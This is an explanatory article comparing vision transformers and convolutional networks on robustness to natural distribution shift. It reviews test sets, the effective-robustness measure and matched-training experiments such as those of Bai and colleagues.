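# Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks to natural distribution shift?

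## The two kinds of network, the test sets and the accuracy trend

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two kinds of neural network for recognising what an image shows. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small learned filters at every position of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, an operation in which each patch takes a weighted mix of information from other patches. CNNs dominated image recognition through the 2010s. Transformers came from language processing. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced one for machine translation, and transformers became competitive with CNNs on images in 2020.

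Both kinds of network make more mistakes on images that differ from the ones they trained on. Researchers call this difference natural distribution shift when it comes from collecting real images in another way, without altering them by computer. Examples include photographs from other websites and paintings of objects that the network knows only from photographs. From 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers lose less accuracy under such shifts than CNNs do. When later groups matched the training of the two kinds or used newer CNNs, most of the advantage shrank or disappeared. People still disagree about what advantage remains, partly over facts and partly because "more robust" has more than one meaning.

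### What a convolutional layer computes

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the standard description of a convolutional layer. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the input. At each location, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value under it and adds up the products to get the output for that location.

A 3×3 kernel with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges. Over an evenly lit area the products cancel and the output is 0. Where dark pixels (value 0) lie on the left and bright ones (value 1) on the right, the output is 3. The outputs together form a map of where the image has this kind of edge. A colour image has three input maps, and the layer applies a separate kernel to each and adds the results. A layer has many such sets of kernels and produces one output map per set. The weights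 are learned in training rather than set by hand.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, so if an object moves in the image, its trace in the output moves with it (translation equivariance). The layer is also local, so each output of a 3×3 kernel depends on only nine neighbouring input values. A second such layer widens the input region to 5×5, and each further layer adds two pixels to the width. At that rate, it would take 112 layers before any output depended on both the left and right edges of an image 224 pixels wide. Real CNNs need far fewer because they shrink the grid between stages, but they still combine information from distant parts of the image only after several layers.

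### What a self-attention layer computes

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the plain vision transformer. The network cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). One learned linear map turns each list into a vector. This first step is called the "patchify stem". Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* that it is equivalent to a convolution, so even the purest vision transformer contains one. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, because nothing later in the network would otherwise record where the patch came from. It also puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, and the classifier uses the final state of that vector to predict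 the image's class.

A stack of identical blocks follows. Each block has a self-attention layer, then a small ordinary network that processes each patch vector separately.

1. Three learned linear maps turn each patch vector into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*.
2. For a given patch, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every patch, itself included. A large product means a good match.
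3. It divides these scores by the square root of *d*, the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because they suspected that large scores leave the next operation with almost no gradient to learn from.
4. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The output for the patch is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In matrix form, with one row per patch:

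A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d)

output = A v

With only three patches and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the patch's new content comes from the best match. A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own learned maps, and combines the results. The smallest of the three standard ViT models has 12 heads per layer.

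The attention formula does not include the distance between patches. A patch in the top left corner can take most of its new content from one in the bottom right, even in the first layer, if its query matches the other's key. Vaswani and colleagues describe this in terms of path length. Self-attention links any two positions in a constant number of steps, while a convolution with a kernel of width *k*, over a sequence of *n* positions, needs a stack of roughly *n/k* layers. However, self-attention has to compare every patch with every other, which for 196 patches means about 38,000 weights per head and layer.

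The two kinds of network also differ in how they weight their inputs. A convolution learns weights for relative positions, such as the pixel above or the pixel to the left, and these stay fixed after training. An attention layer computes new attention weights for each image from its content.

Trained vision transformers do use their ability to combine information from distant parts of an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads cover most of the image even in the lowest layers. Other heads in the same layers gather information from nearby, and the researchers suspect that these do much the same job as early convolutions. So a vision transformer can learn something like a CNN in places, and apparently it does.

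This freedom means that a ViT needs more training data, because it has to learn most spatial relations from examples, while a CNN has locality and translation equivariance built into every layer. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed the ResNets. Competitive transformers are therefore usually trained with extra data or heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and either could affect robustness independently of attention.

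### Six families of model

Most of the evidence comes from six families of networks. The sizes below are in millions of learned parameters. The sizes for ViT come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, those for ResNet and DeiT from *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), and those for the other three from *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022).

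| Family | Kind | Approximate date | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CNN | 2016 | 25 (ResNet-50) |
| BiT | CNN | 2020 | 25 to 936 |
| ViT | vision transformer | 2020 | 86 to 632 |
| DeiT | vision transformer | 2021 | 22 (DeiT-S) |
| Swin | vision transformer | 2021 | 87 to 195 (Swin-B and Swin-L) |
| ConvNeXt | modern CNN | 2022 | 88 to 348 (B, L and XL) |

ResNet is the classic deep CNN. Each of its blocks adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 is the usual baseline in robustness papers. BiT ("Big Transfer") is a set of ResNets, some of them very large, that use different normalization layers and are pretrained on a larger dataset before they are finally trained on ImageNet.

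ViT is the plain transformer of the previous section. DeiT is a recipe for training the same design on ImageNet alone, relying mostly on strong data augmentation. Swin departs further from ViT. It starts with patches of 4×4 pixels and restricts attention to windows 7 patches wide, then shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. A first-layer window is therefore only 28 pixels across. This lack of global attention in Swin's early layers complicates any attempt to attribute robustness to global attention.

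ConvNeXt is fully convolutional, with no self-attention, but it adopts training methods and smaller parts from transformers, such as their activation function and normalization method. It is the main example of a "modern CNN" in this debate.

### The test sets

Researchers train nearly all of these models on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and measure in-distribution accuracy on its separate validation set of 50,000 images. To test robustness, they run the trained models on other images of the same classes, without further training.

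Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguished natural from synthetic shifts in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and most later work follows their definitions. A shift is natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues call computer-generated blur and fog "natural corruptions" because blur and fog also occur in nature, but these corruptions are synthetic by the definition used here.

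Five natural sets come up again and again.

ImageNet-V2 is a set of new images collected by following the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. People do about equally well on both sets, but models lose several percentage points of accuracy on the new one, so small differences in collection are enough to lower their accuracy.

ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet. One critic found problems with its labels but still reported a substantial drop in accuracy after accounting for them.

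ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs in 200 classes, downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist, DuckDuckGo and other sites and filtered to keep only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This filtering may bias comparisons against ResNets.

ImageNet-R holds renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, sculptures, embroidery and so on. ImageNet-Sketch holds sketches for the full list of classes.

These last two test sets count as natural because they contain real images that people collected and did not alter. But the images are artworks and drawings. A model that recognises an embroidered dog can do without the surface texture of photographs, which is a different ability from recognising a dog photographed with a new camera in a new country. Taori and colleagues also warn that large web collections used as extra training data may contain renditions that ImageNet lacks. A test set of drawings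 is hardly a shift for a model already trained on many drawings.

If a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, its accuracy should be compared with ImageNet accuracy on those same classes, as Taori and colleagues do.

ImageNet-C is the most common synthetic test set. It applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital, to ImageNet images at five levels of severity each, giving 75 versions. Stylized-ImageNet uses style transfer to destroy local texture while keeping the object's overall shape, so that texture and shape cues conflict.

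Synthetic test sets mostly can't stand in for natural ones, even though a computer can produce them without limit. Across the non-standard models in the collection of Taori and colleagues (those with a robustness technique or extra training data), the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. A transformer's lead on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that it will also lead on photographs from a different source.

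### The accuracy trend and effective robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls 14 points from ImageNet, while the first model's falls only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

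Counting lost points is still too crude, because the loss one should expect depends on how accurate the model is. If one plots many models, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical, they fall close to a curve. This is the accuracy trend. Write *b*(*x*) for the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

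ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − b(in-distribution accuracy of f)

A model on the curve has ρ = 0. A positive ρ means the model does better on the shifted images than models of its accuracy normally do.

To find *b*, Taori and colleagues first rescale both accuracies with the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. On the stretched scale they fit a straight line:

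logit(b(x)) = m · logit(x) + c

The fit uses only standard models, 78 of them, which learned from ImageNet alone and without any special robustness technique.

An invented trend with m = 1 and c = −0.7 predicts 66.5% accuracy under shift for the first model above and 81.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is +8.5 and −5.7 points. The trend predicts a loss of 13.5 points for a model with 80% accuracy on the original test set and 8.3 points for one with 90%, so counting lost points alone would make more accurate models look too robust.

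For example, EfficientNet-L2, a very large CNN trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, and the actual drop is 7.5, so its effective robustness ρ is 1.1 points. That is high for this test set, where the highest value among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50 was 2.1. On ImageNet-R, values in the same testbed reach 29.1, so two points of effective robustness, which is a lot on ImageNet-V2, is very little there.

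ViT papers often compare against the BiT models, which are CNNs. All five BiT models in the published figures lie 0.3 to 1.4 points below the ImageNet-V2 trend, so a transformer exactly on the trend would beat them on this measure without being unusual.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the trend holds across more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of image. It used the probit (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve) instead of the logit, which makes little practical difference. For ImageNet-V2, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variance across 219 models. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line rather than off it.

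The accuracy trend does not hold everywhere. On slides of tumour tissue from a hospital not included in the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. The fit was also loose for some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. Without a tight trend, there is no baseline for measuring effective robustness. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet do have such a baseline, at least for standard models, for which Taori and colleagues report fits of 1.00 and 0.95.

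The choice of models used to fit the line is a harder problem for comparing architectures. If the line is fitted to models trained only on ImageNet, a transformer with large-scale pretraining gets credit for its data as well as its design. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline may depend on more than accuracy, and they name architecture as a possible factor.

A poor model can also have high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested networks hardened against adversarial attack, and on neighbouring video frames their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. Yet the hardened ResNet-50s scored on average 8.5 points lower on those frames than the ordinary version. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change a technique makes to accuracy on the shifted data.

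### Three questions

The claim that transformers are more robust can mean that they score higher on the shifted images, that they lose less accuracy than expected from their in-distribution accuracy, or that their architecture causes either advantage.

Someone choosing between two released checkpoints (sets of trained weights) needs only their shifted accuracy, measured on images as close as possible to those the model will be used on. Effective robustness is for someone who wants to know whether a model does better under shift than its standard accuracy predicts. On the testbed of Taori and colleagues, which predates ViT, changing the architecture added little to shifted accuracy beyond what higher standard accuracy explained.

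Neither shifted accuracy nor effective robustness shows what causes a difference between the networks. Bai and colleagues complained that early comparisons used a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a ViT with 86 million, and that the two had different training data, numbers of epochs and augmentation. They therefore trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S of similar size for 100 epochs each, on ImageNet only, and reached in-distribution accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. When in-distribution accuracy is equal, the trend predicts the same shifted accuracy for both networks, so whichever scores higher on the shifted images also has the higher effective robustness. The cause of any difference is still unclear, because the models at first differed in their training recipe (optimizer, learning-rate schedule, epochs, augmentation and regularization, taken together), with three kinds of strong augmentation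 for the DeiT-S and none for the ResNet-50.

The obvious way to separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe is to train both kinds of network with the same recipe. Pinto and colleagues object that this can severely weaken one of them, since each kind has a recipe that suits it, so they compare each at its best. Their comparison is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

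## The case that transformers are more robust

People who think transformers are more robust can cite a mechanism as well as measurements. Self-attention computes new weights for every image, so if part of an object is hidden, blurred or painted unusually, a transformer can in principle rely more on the parts that still look familiar, however far apart they are. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) explain their results this way in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, attribute transformers' robustness to a combination of self-attention and better pretraining.

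In four papers from 2021, transformers beat CNNs on most of the shifted images that the researchers tested. A fifth paper from that year, by Bai and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. They considered the earlier comparisons unfair, so they trained a transformer and a CNN of similar size to the same accuracy, and the transformer still did much better on shifted images.

### Pretraining on larger datasets

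Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared released checkpoints of ViT and BiT in three versions: trained only on ImageNet, pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 13 million images by their count), and pretrained on JFT-300M (300 million images). The pretrained models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for one ViT and two BiT models. ViT-L/16 is the "Large" ViT with patches 16 pixels wide and has about 300 million parameters. BiT R101x3 is a ResNet with 101 layers at three times the usual width. It is the closest to ViT-L/16 in size, with about 400 million parameters. BiT R152x4 has more than 900 million.

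| Pretraining | Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet only) | ViT-L/16 | 76.5 | 17.9 | 6.7 |
| None (ImageNet only) | BiT R101x3 | 80.3 | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| None (ImageNet only) | BiT R152x4 | 80.4 | 25.8 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT R101x3 | 84.5 | 35.9 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT R152x4 | 84.8 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
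| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |
| JFT-300M | BiT R101x3 | 86.3 | 62.6 | 40.2 |
| JFT-300M | BiT R152x4 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 51.2 |

When both models are trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 scores 6.6 points lower than R101x3 on ImageNet-R. It scores 4.7 points higher after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 2.6 points higher after pretraining on JFT-300M. The order reverses in the same way on ImageNet-A. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets if they have enough pretraining data.

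Higher standard accuracy explains part of the reversal, because ViT-L/16 starts 3.8 points behind R101x3 on ImageNet itself and ends up slightly ahead. Pairs with equal ImageNet accuracy make a better test. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the smaller ViT-B/16 and BiT R50x3 both score about 84% on ImageNet, but ViT-B/16 is ahead on both natural test sets, by 4 points on ImageNet-R and 6 points on ImageNet-A. It also has less than half as many parameters (86 million, compared with 207 million for R50x3). This is probably the best result for transformers in the paper.

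After pre-training on JFT-300M, the same kind of comparison favours the CNNs. ViT-L/16 and R152x4 are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet, but R152x4 is 3.2 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 7.2 points ahead on ImageNet-A. R50x3 also beats ViT-B/16 on both sets, although it now leads by 0.8 points on ImageNet too. In both pairs the CNN has more than twice as many parameters, so one can still argue that transformers reach a given level of robustness with a smaller network, but they don't show higher effective robustness on these two test sets. On the synthetic ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 still leads R152x4, with 76.1% against 73.4%.

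Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared how accuracy changes with model size. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the ViTs improved from 25.5% to 55.9% on ImageNet-A as they grew from 86 to 632 million parameters. The ResNets improved from 11.4% to 51.2%, but they had to grow from 23 to 965 million parameters. The researchers expected the gap between ViTs and ResNets to widen further with larger models. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, they saw this scaling advantage for ViTs only on ImageNet-C.

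### The 4.3-times figure

Paul and Chen reported a much larger lead. They tested ViT and BiT checkpoints, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on six test sets. ViT-L/16 scored 28.10% on ImageNet-A, which they describe as 4.3 times the accuracy of BiT R101x3. R101x3 is a somewhat larger network with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (84.7%, against 85.15% for ViT-L/16). On ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 had a mean corruption error of 45.5, compared with 58.3 for R101x3. This measures a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an early CNN, so lower is better. Paul and Chen acknowledge that the training recipes differed, since ViT used dropout and the Adam optimizer and BiT used neither.

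Paul and Chen's appendix contradicts their factor of 4.3. It lists each BiT model's accuracy on ImageNet-A with ImageNet training alone, and how many points the model gained from ImageNet-21k. R101x3 scored 4.29% and gained 6.14 points, reaching 10.4%, so ViT-L/16 was 2.7 times as accurate. R101x1 scored 3.11% and gained 3.30 points, reaching 6.4%, which gives a ratio of about 4.4. The published factor therefore seems to come from R101x1, which has 45 million parameters, about a seventh as many as ViT-L/16.

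Even a ratio of 2.7 is probably too high. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested models with the same names and pretraining data as Paul and Chen's. The two groups' results for ViT-L/16 are almost identical (28.12% and 28.10%), but Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 25.0% for R101x3, more than twice Paul and Chen's 10.4%. With the higher figure, the transformer leads by only about 3 percentage points.

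Another result suggests that BiT scored lower than it could have in Paul and Chen's tests. They also measured accuracy on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet images while masking parts of them. With nothing masked, the BiT model R101x3 scored 79%, though its published accuracy is 84.7%. The sampling error for 1,000 images is only about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On the same images, ViT-L/16 was about 2 points below its published accuracy. One possible cause of BiT's low score is the way they resized or cropped its images.

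Mondal and Jagtap repeated the 4.3-times figure as recently as February 2026. Their survey of transformer reliability, *In Transformer We Trust?*, gives it as "28.1% versus 6.5%" and attributes the difference largely to a preference for shape over texture. Earlier in the same section, they cite Bai and colleagues on unfair comparisons between large pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs, but they don't connect this criticism with the 4.3-times figure.

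### Transformers trained on ImageNet alone

When networks are pretrained on large datasets, it is hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from the architecture and how much from the data. Paul and Chen found that pretraining a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k, instead of training it on ImageNet alone, raised its score from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R, with no change to the architecture. Comparisons between networks trained only on ImageNet avoid this confusion between architecture and data.

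The most dramatic of these comparisons is an occlusion test. Naseer and colleagues divided each ImageNet validation image into a 14×14 grid and blacked out some of the squares. With a random half of the squares blacked out, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. With 90% of the image blacked out, the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly. Transformers also did better when the researchers blacked out mainly the object or mainly the background.

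To see why, Naseer and colleagues compared each network's final features for the whole image with those for the image missing half its squares. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. The DeiTs also kept more of their accuracy than CNNs when they shuffled the patches, and a version without position vectors coped even better with shuffling. They concluded that the benefit came from attention, which can move to whatever squares remain, and not from position vectors helping the transformer reconstruct the missing content.

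This test is limited evidence about natural shift, because black squares are a synthetic shift and suit DeiT unusually well. The squares coincide with DeiT's 16×16 patches, so each patch is either intact or completely blank, while a ResNet's filters run across artificial edges all over the image. The training recipes also differ. DeiT's standard recipe includes random erasing, which blanks out part of a training image, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image over another.

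Bai and colleagues measured the effect of CutMix in a related test, where an attacker places a few small textured patches on the image to fool the network. DeiT-S resisted the attack on 47.7% of images and an ordinary ResNet-50 on 19.7%, but a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix resisted it on 49.1%. One change to the training images closed a 28-point gap that had looked like a difference between architectures. Black squares might not give exactly the same result, but the contrast between 70% and 0.1% is weak evidence about attention until someone repeats that test with matched augmentation.

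Naseer and colleagues also measured corruption error, which was 54.6 for DeiT-S and 76.7 for ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, an augmentation method meant to protect against corruptions, lowered its error to 65.3. DeiT-S still had a lower error, though the two models were trained with different kinds of augmentation.

In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared DeiTs with a BiT R50x1 trained only on ImageNet, and with a second copy of the BiT trained with DeiT's augmentation. They tested corruptions and changes of background, texture and style. Transformers with the same number of parameters or fewer were more than 5 points ahead under most of these shifts. DeiT's augmentation improved BiT by about 4 points on corruptions, but most of the DeiTs remained ahead of it. DeiT-S was also more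 accurate than both BiTs on ImageNet, so some lead on the shifted images would be expected too.

Of the tests Zhang and colleagues ran, only the style tests involve natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, most DeiTs scored higher than the BiTs, but they lost about as many points compared with their accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that transformers have no special advantage when the shift is from photographs to artworks. More accurate models usually lose fewer points anyway, so an equal loss is not evidence of effective robustness.

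Zhang and colleagues' results on DomainNet are more favourable to transformers. This dataset contains photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and quick doodles of the same classes of object. They trained each network on one style and tested it on another, for seven pairs of styles. DeiT-S beat BiT on all seven, with an average accuracy of 43.2% against 36.8%. When the training images were photographs, DeiT-S's accuracy also dropped over 4 points less than BiT's on the new style. When the training images were clip art or paintings, there was no obvious difference in the drop. The researchers suspect that transformers make better use of pretraining when the new training images resemble those used in pretraining.

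Zhang and colleagues also let DeiT-S and BiT, a CNN, learn from unlabelled images in the target style. The self-supervised method they tried cut DeiT-S's average lead on DomainNet by more than half, with DeiT-S at 47.4% and BiT at 45.0%. With two other methods, the lead stayed between 5 and 6 points. The CNN's deficit therefore depends partly on its training method, at least where unlabelled target images are available.

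Small transformers with no extra pretraining aren't always more robust than CNNs. In tests by Paul and Chen, ViT-S/16 scored 26.1% on ImageNet-R, less than a point above ResNet-50. An EfficientNetV2, a CNN with an added module that brings in context from the whole image, scored 32.7% with 14 million parameters, against 22 million for the ViT. It also scored slightly higher on ImageNet-A. Paul and Chen count such modules as a form of attention and take the result as evidence that attention in general helps, since most of the CNNs with such modules beat a plain ResNet-50. But these models are still CNNs, so the result supports the value of global context more than it supports transformers. Paul and Chen also acknowledge that the models had different training recipes.

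### Equal size and equal accuracy

Bai and colleagues controlled for two of these complications by comparing a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 that were similar in size and, after 100 epochs of training, almost equally accurate on ImageNet. DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. DeiT-S was also clearly ahead on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and standard accuracy can't explain any of these leads.

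The training recipes were still different, so Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing how they trained the ResNet-50. First they copied DeiT's recipe as a whole. This raised the ResNet-50 only to 4.5% on ImageNet-A, and they suspected that the full recipe over-regularized it. They then changed one part at a time and kept whatever helped:

1. The standard ResNet recipe cuts the learning rate tenfold at three fixed points. Lowering it smoothly along a cosine curve gave slightly better results on all the test sets, so they kept the cosine schedule.
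2. They replaced the ResNet's usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Everything got worse, so they went back to SGD.
3. They tried combinations of three kinds of augmentation: RandAugment, which applies random distortions, Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix.

The table shows the results. All columns are accuracies in per cent except the one for ImageNet-C, which gives the mean corruption error.

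| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, SGD and cosine | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, AdamW and cosine | 76.4 | 3.1 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50, SGD and cosine, RandAugment + Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
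| ResNet-50, SGD and cosine, RandAugment + CutMix | 76.7 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, SGD and cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best recipe overall, RandAugment with Mixup, nearly doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A and cut the gap with DeiT-S from 9 points to 5.9. This ResNet-50 was 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet, but that doesn't explain the remaining gap, because the version trained with RandAugment and CutMix had practically the same ImageNet accuracy as DeiT-S and also scored 6.3% on ImageNet-A.

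Bai and colleagues chose the best training recipe by its scores on the shifted test sets themselves, which if anything helps the ResNet-50. But they searched only a few settings, one after another, and always trained for 100 epochs, so a recipe outside this search might do better. Their conclusion that the recipe is not the main cause is therefore supported only for the recipes they tried, on a ResNet whose design dates from 2016.

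Transformers also led in other comparisons. On all three shifted sets, a DeiT with about 10 million parameters outperformed a ResNet-18 with about 12 million. When both used DeiT's training recipe, DeiT-S beat a ResNet-101 with twice as many parameters by 3.4 points on ImageNet-A.

Another result in the same paper is a reason for caution in attributing a gap to attention. Bai and colleagues also trained both networks to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. Under a strong attack, DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 32.3%. When they replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, the smoother one that transformers use, it also reached 40.3%, so this one small component had caused the whole difference. They did not report a similar swap for the natural shift, so their experiments do not show whether attention or some other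 component of DeiT-S produces its lead on ImageNet-A.

### Distillation and a hybrid network

Bai and colleagues tried two more ways to find out whether the advantage comes from the architecture. One was distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained "teacher" network. If a transformer's robustness came from what it had learned about the classes, such as which ones are similar, distillation might transfer some of it to a CNN.

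A ResNet-50 trained by distillation from DeiT-S gained very little of its teacher's robustness. It nearly matched the teacher's accuracy on ImageNet (76.7% against 76.8%) but scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, where the teacher scored 12.2% and a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe but no teacher scored 4.5%. With the roles swapped, the DeiT-S student scored 10.9% on ImageNet-A, although its ResNet-50 teacher scored 4.5%. Each student scored close to other networks of its own kind, regardless of its teacher. The results on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet followed the same pattern.

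This result fits the view that architecture matters, and Bai and colleagues say it "arguably" supports that view. The evidence is indirect because the student learns to match the teacher only on ImageNet training images, and two networks that agree on those images can still behave differently on others. The ResNet-50 student also used DeiT's training recipe, which does not suit it, and scored 5.2%, below the 6.3% that a ResNet-50 reached with a better recipe and no teacher.

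In the other attempt, Bai and colleagues built a hybrid of about 21 million parameters by feeding the output of a late block of ResNet-18 into their 10-million-parameter DeiT. They trained it with DeiT's recipe. The hybrid beat a ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than the pure transformer. They took this as a sign that self-attention is essential to the transformer's advantage.

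Adding a stack of attention layers to a CNN gained 1.1 points on natural images, a small part of the 7.7-point lead that DeiT-S had over a ResNet-50 with the same recipe. If that ResNet-50 is the one that scored 4.5%, the hybrid reached about 5.6%, which is again below the best ResNet-50. The rest of the gap could come from the hybrid's convolutions, its smaller number of attention layers or its lack of DeiT's patchify stem, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

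### Longer training

Pinto and colleagues object that training for only 100 epochs handicaps DeiT, whose standard recipe runs for 300. Results from Bai and colleagues support this, since DeiT-S rises from 76.8% to 79.9% on ImageNet when trained for 300 epochs. The two networks in the main comparison were equally accurate partly because the transformer was trained for less time than its standard recipe specifies.

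Bai and colleagues had anticipated the problem and repeated the comparison, training both kinds of network with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe. DeiT-S then beat ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it was also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet, and they called this comparison unfair. They therefore compared each DeiT with a deeper ResNet of similar accuracy.

| Test set (300 epochs) | ResNet-101 | DeiT-S | ResNet-200 | DeiT-B |
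|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
| ImageNet-C error | 45.8 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.9 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 17.9 |

The transformers still lead on every shifted set, so their advantage does not depend on the short training. On ImageNet-A, however, the lead is now 1.6 points for the smaller pair and 4.1 for the larger, compared with 9.0 in the original comparison and 5.9 against the best ResNet-50.

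These gaps slightly understate the transformers' advantage, because each ResNet is 0.3 points more accurate on ImageNet than the transformer it is compared with. Among the three ResNets trained for 300 epochs, each extra point on ImageNet comes with three to four extra points on ImageNet-A. Interpolating between them suggests that a ResNet as accurate on ImageNet as DeiT-S would score about 16.3% on ImageNet-A, and one as accurate as DeiT-B about 22.8%. By this rough estimate, the transformers lead by 2.9 and 5.1 points.

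All four networks, however, used DeiT's recipe. At 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 had lower accuracy on ImageNet-A with that recipe than with one chosen for it, so a ResNet-101 or ResNet-200 with a more suitable recipe might close more of the gap. ResNet-101 needed twice as many parameters as DeiT-S to match its accuracy, which matters when model size is limited.

Bai and colleagues conclude from these runs that transformers are "truly much more robust" than CNNs on out-of-distribution images. Their only evidence on natural shifts is ImageNet-A, because the other two sets are synthetic. ImageNet-A was also filtered with a ResNet-50, which may put ResNets at a disadvantage. They did not test on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so their comparison of matched networks provides no evidence about newly collected photographs, unusual scenes or drawings.

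## The case that modern convolutional networks are as robust

Most of the CNNs that lost to transformers in the 2021 comparisons were ResNets or close relatives, and the ResNet design dates from the mid-2010s. Those results don't show whether a CNN with newer parts and training methods would also lose. Researchers at Facebook AI Research and UC Berkeley published such a CNN, ConvNeXt, in January 2022. In later comparisons between ConvNeXt and transformers of similar size, the differences on shifted images are mostly small and don't all favour the same side.

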